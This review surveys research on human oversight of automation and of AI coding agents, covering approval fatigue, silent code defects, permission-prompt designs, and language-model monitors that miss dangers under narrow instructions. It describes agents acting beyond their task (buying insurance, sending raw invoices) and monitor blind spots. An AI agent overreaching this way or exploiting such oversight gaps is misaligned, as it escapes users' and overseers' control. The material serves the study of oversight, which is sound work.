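The opposing argument is that final authority is useless to an unconscious pilot and dangerous for one who has mistaken down for up. The time available matters more here than whether people or machines are better in general. When an aircraft must pull up within half a second, the pilot has no time to weigh the options, so an automatic system takes away little choice. A crew choosing where to land with a sick passenger has several minutes and may know things the computer does not, so a warning or a suggestion is enough.

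An automatic system can also act on the same false information that misleads the operator. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Software that relied on this single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The same fault set off a false stall warning and affected the instruments on one side of the cockpit, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong while struggling with the controls. This was a common-cause failure, because one fault made the software act wrongly and also confused the pilots. With a second sensor for comparison, the software could have detected the disagreement and stopped.

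### Returning the task to the operator

Better alarms do not keep the operator's mind on the work. Wiener later argued that designers should reconsider the usual advice to make people monitors of automatic devices, and should give people a more active role again. One way to do this without giving up automation is to return a task to the operator for short periods.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the same three tasks as the 1993 experiment, in three half-hour sessions. In the first 40 minutes, all groups tended to miss the automated engine monitor's failures. Some people kept the monitor throughout, for comparison. In the middle of the second session, one group had to watch the engines without it for ten minutes, and in another group only those who had been monitoring poorly had to. The monitor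 then came back on, and both groups caught significantly more of its failures in the periods that followed.

The improvement may have come from practice at spotting engine faults. But a telephone call also restored the performance of Mackworth's subjects, so any interruption might have helped. The comparison groups had no interruption, so either explanation is possible. The experiment also covered only about 40 minutes after the manual period, so an employer would still have to find out how often to repeat that period.

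Switching a task between manual and automated control seems to do little harm, at least in the short term. In one of their 1992 experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then automated one of the tasks for ten minutes, then returned it to manual control. They repeated this cycle four times and found no lasting drop in performance after the return. However, each version of the experiment had only six people, so it could easily have missed a small effect. People also noticed only 25 to 50 percent of the small deviations in the automated task, depending on the task.

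A manual period has its own risks, because people make mistakes that the automation would avoid. Airlines can schedule manual periods in calm weather at a safe height. Wiener and Curry noticed that many pilots already switched off the autopilot regularly to keep up their flying skills. A nuclear plant has fewer safe opportunities and may have to rely on simulators.

### Automation that adapts to the operator

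Fixed schedules don't account for whether the operator is busy, bored or tired. Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does as conditions change. In one version, sensors record signals such as the operator's heart rate, pupil size and eye movements. Software uses these to estimate workload, then takes over a task if the person seems overloaded or returns one if they seem to have too little to do.

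*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation. On average, adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety-related measures, such as noticing critical events, by about 0.30. An improvement of 0.30 means that the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62 percent of people without it. Gains were largest when systems responded to the operator's state, and smallest and least consistent when they responded to mistakes. Some operators found it stressful to have a machine take over whenever they faltered.

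These averages combine comparisons with manual control and comparisons with ordinary automation, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from adapting. The studies also contained almost no evidence on whether people keep their skills over time.

It also matters whether automation switches itself on or a person decides to use it. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do several simulated flight tasks with automation that responded to their estimated workload. In some sessions the automation switched itself on, and in others the aviators decided whether to accept its help. The aviators understood the situation better when they could decide, and they spent less time needlessly checking tasks the automation was doing.

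In some sessions, a display also showed what the automation was doing and why. The display increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring the system, although Johnson recommends such explanations and Billings thought that each side needed to know the other's intentions. Explanations take time to read, which may be why the display did not help people who already had several tasks. Vogl and colleagues suggest showing it only on request or in certain phases of flight. Every session used adaptive automation, so the results help designers choose between versions of it but don't show whether any version is better than ordinary automation.

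Asking for consent can also fail, because an operator who is overloaded or asleep may not answer. Waiting for mistakes means acting late. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) suggest that predicting how well a person would take over if the automation failed may work better, and they studied whether workload, fatigue and trust could help make that prediction.

A wrong prediction could be dangerous because someone with little to do may be relaxed and ready to take over, or may be falling asleep. Returning a task could help someone who is ready, but it would take the automation away from someone falling asleep when they need it most. The system therefore has to check that the person is responding before it hands over control, and it must be able to keep the vehicle safe if they are not.

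## Studies of people and AI models overseeing AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by editing code, running commands or sending emails. A person either approves its actions one at a time or reviews the finished work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74 percent of 86 deployed systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

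### Reviewing text instead of watching a dial

A gauge has a safe range, so the person watching it knows what a fault looks like. Someone reviewing an agent's code has to work out what the code should do and whether it does that. Faulty code can run without errors, pass its tests and look well written.

Several earlier findings should still apply to people overseeing AI agents. In the original complacency experiments, competing tasks drew attention away from automated gauges, and people hand work to an agent so they can do something else. Reviewers can also look directly at evidence of a fault without noticing it.

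The vigilance decrement may matter less in code review, because the code stays on the screen for as long as the reviewer wants, whereas the signal in many vigilance experiments vanished within seconds. Approval prompts are more like traditional watchkeeping, because the person answers the same question dozens of times a day and the right answer is nearly always yes.

Reviewing can also be harder work than it feels. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with understanding code increased people's workload. They had to check the AI's explanation as well as understand the code.

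### Code that looks fine

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in another, and had a silent defect that passed them in the third. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

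In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the faulty version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The researchers measured oversight in three ways. They asked participants how confident they were and how thoroughly they had checked. They recorded participants' heart rate and behavior, including the tests they ran, their questions to the agent and their eye movements. They also recorded whether participants had fixed the defect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result.

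| Step | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two in different ways. Almost everyone did some checking, but many checks were too general to find anything, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five tasks, participants produced output that showed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

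Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. On average, they were almost as confident in those tasks as in the ones where they fixed the defect. Their ratings of thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had fixed it, averaging 3.5 for missed defects and 4.1 for fixed ones. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, although these groups had only six and seven people.

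Participants spent almost 11 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the defect and less than 6 on the others. They must have spent some of the extra time on repairs, so the difference does not show that slower checking finds more defects. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished successful reviews from failed ones, so a device like a driver monitoring system would have been of little use for detecting failed reviews.

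Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds, but recognised more of the defects in the second. This improvement is the opposite of a vigilance decrement. However, the researchers showed participants their first-round results between rounds, and feedback kept Mackworth's subjects alert too. The study had no comparison group that saw no results, so the improvement could have come from feedback, practice or both.

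A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because only six people were in the second situation. Chance or differences between the tasks probably explain part of the drop. People who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed 39 percent, so if the effect of the visible failure had only worn off, the rate should have fallen to about 39 percent, not 9.

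Participants fixed 75 percent of the defects in the easiest task and 8 percent in the hardest, so the overall detection rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The tasks were also short and had no consequences. One participant said they felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents. The approval rate alone cannot confirm what many people suspect, that users have "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of requests.

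Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

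| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

If a tester and the automated check both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked and 5 percent of those it allowed, so the testers and the check did not fail independently.

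Anthropic was testing its own product, and the announcement gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, so the check may also have blocked many harmless commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The decline over a session may not be due only to fatigue, because people who never read the prompts get through more of them and could be overrepresented among those who reached 50. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14 and 89 percent.

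*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

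Some users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files, so even an attentive user could have approved it. Some reports belong to both groups.

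### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it over time. Overseers need to concentrate, understand what the agent is doing and have some skill in the underlying work, but people who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at all three. This extends Bainbridge's argument about the operators of automated plants.

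They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve any plan that sounds fluent and is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce such plans, which would make scrutiny even harder.

The paper presents no new data, but it makes a good case that overseers have too much to read, have too many roles, and take shortcuts. For example, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code.

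Mitchell and colleagues infer lasting damage from research on older automation, users' own accounts, and studies of people who used AI for work such as writing essays. Having an AI write an essay is different from checking an agent's work. A decline within a session does not prove lasting damage either, because a tired reviewer may recover by the next morning.

*Looks Fine to Me* offers mixed evidence on whether using agents erodes the skill needed to oversee them. Skilled programmers fixed more defects, so a loss of skill would matter. But people who often used agents did no worse than people who rarely did, which is some evidence against a rapid decline. With 36 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect. A direct test would randomly assign programmers to spend several months either reviewing agents' code or writing their own, then give everyone code with the same planted defects.

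The feedback loop is also a prediction. It depends on developers rewarding approval without checking whether the approved work is good, so a developer who tests the code separately would weaken it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. Usage data suggest that people adapt to some extent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. The number of interruptions does not show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

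### Remedies and how well researchers have tested them

A better approval prompt could show what an action will lead to. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoices into a file and asks for permission to send it. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats.

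| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Description and exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two formats could be due to chance. Even with the best format, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though they knew to look for them. That format would also take someone who answers 100 prompts a day 55 minutes instead of 27, which may be more than people will put up with.

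Users could instead set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying travel insurance, went beyond the task. People who reviewed each action blocked 60 percent of these, while people who first set rules for types of action, such as spending money, blocked 40 percent. This second group mostly chose "ask me" as the rule, then approved two thirds of the requests that went beyond the task. Some may have wanted the extra help, since most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The blocking rate therefore reflects people's preferences as well as their attention.

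Other proposals concern the job as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI and planted errors, which they call canaries. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers, so that one person corrects individual outputs, another looks for trends over weeks, and a third enforces legal requirements. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people checked an AI's grading of student tests. Many went through every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes sending a submarine's crew fewer low-value alerts when the vessel's own data suggest they are busy.

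| Remedy | Evidence with AI systems |
|---|---|
| State the consequence of each action (Hossain and colleagues) | Controlled experiment; benefit over a full log uncertain |
| Set rules in advance (Yan) | Controlled experiment; people blocked fewer unwanted actions |
| Replace most prompts with an automated check (Anthropic) | Large experiment by the product's maker; caught far more dangerous commands |
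| Breaks, rotation, practice and planted errors (Mitchell and colleagues) | Proposals based on earlier research |
| Several layers of oversight (Gaube and colleagues) | Proposal |
| More meaningful work for overseers (Faas and colleagues) | Workshops on what overseers want, but no test of whether they catch more errors |
| Fewer alerts for busy operators (Conklin and colleagues) | Untested hypothesis |

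Planted errors are probably the easiest of the untested remedies to adopt. Anthropic's experiment was such a test, and it was safe because it changed only the text of the prompt, not the command that ran. An employer could run one every week to find out which reviewers had stopped reading, much as airports test their staff with fake weapons.

### AI models as monitors

The automated check in Anthropic's experiment did not get worse as sessions grew longer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that the human vigilance decrement has no obvious counterpart in a language model. But a model can still overlook a danger because its instructions direct it to something else.

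In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models 64 written descriptions of medical scans. Each description mentioned a nodule (a small growth) in the lung and an unrelated, dangerous finding, such as trapped air that had collapsed a lung. The models received each description with three different instructions. The table shows how often they mentioned the dangerous finding.

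| Model | "Report all significant findings" | "Give a detailed work-up of the nodule" | "Report only the nodule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | About 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 100% | 53% | 0% |

The models could apparently identify the danger, since they mentioned it when asked to report everything. In a smaller test of more capable models, GPT-5 never mentioned it under either narrow instruction and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever did, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 percent of cases. Shin found a similar effect with images, where GPT-4o never mentioned a yellow star pasted onto a chest image when asked to count ribs.

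A model told to report only the nodule is following instructions when it mentions nothing else. The request for a detailed work-up is more revealing because it did not forbid mentioning other findings. Shin compares the effect to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to notice something in plain view, but does not claim that they have the same cause.

Shin then had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reread each description and look for omissions. It found the dangerous finding in all 24 cases that the first model had reported incompletely, though 24 cases are too few to rule out a true miss rate as high as 12 percent. Sonnet 4.6 had itself left out about half of the dangerous findings when asked about the nodule, so the open-ended question probably mattered more than the choice of model. It also raised three false alerts on 24 descriptions without a dangerous finding.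 At that rate, if one report in 1,000 omitted something dangerous, there would be about 125 false alerts for each real one.

Shin built the written cases from templates and had two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, score the answers. None of the models was monitoring an agent, so applying the result to monitors is an inference, but it suggests that a monitor told to look only for stolen data might not mention that an agent is deleting files. AI laboratories and government testers have also found that monitoring models miss some misbehaviour. Designers can measure the effect of narrow instructions by planting problems that those instructions do not name, then running the same monitor with narrow instructions and with open ones.
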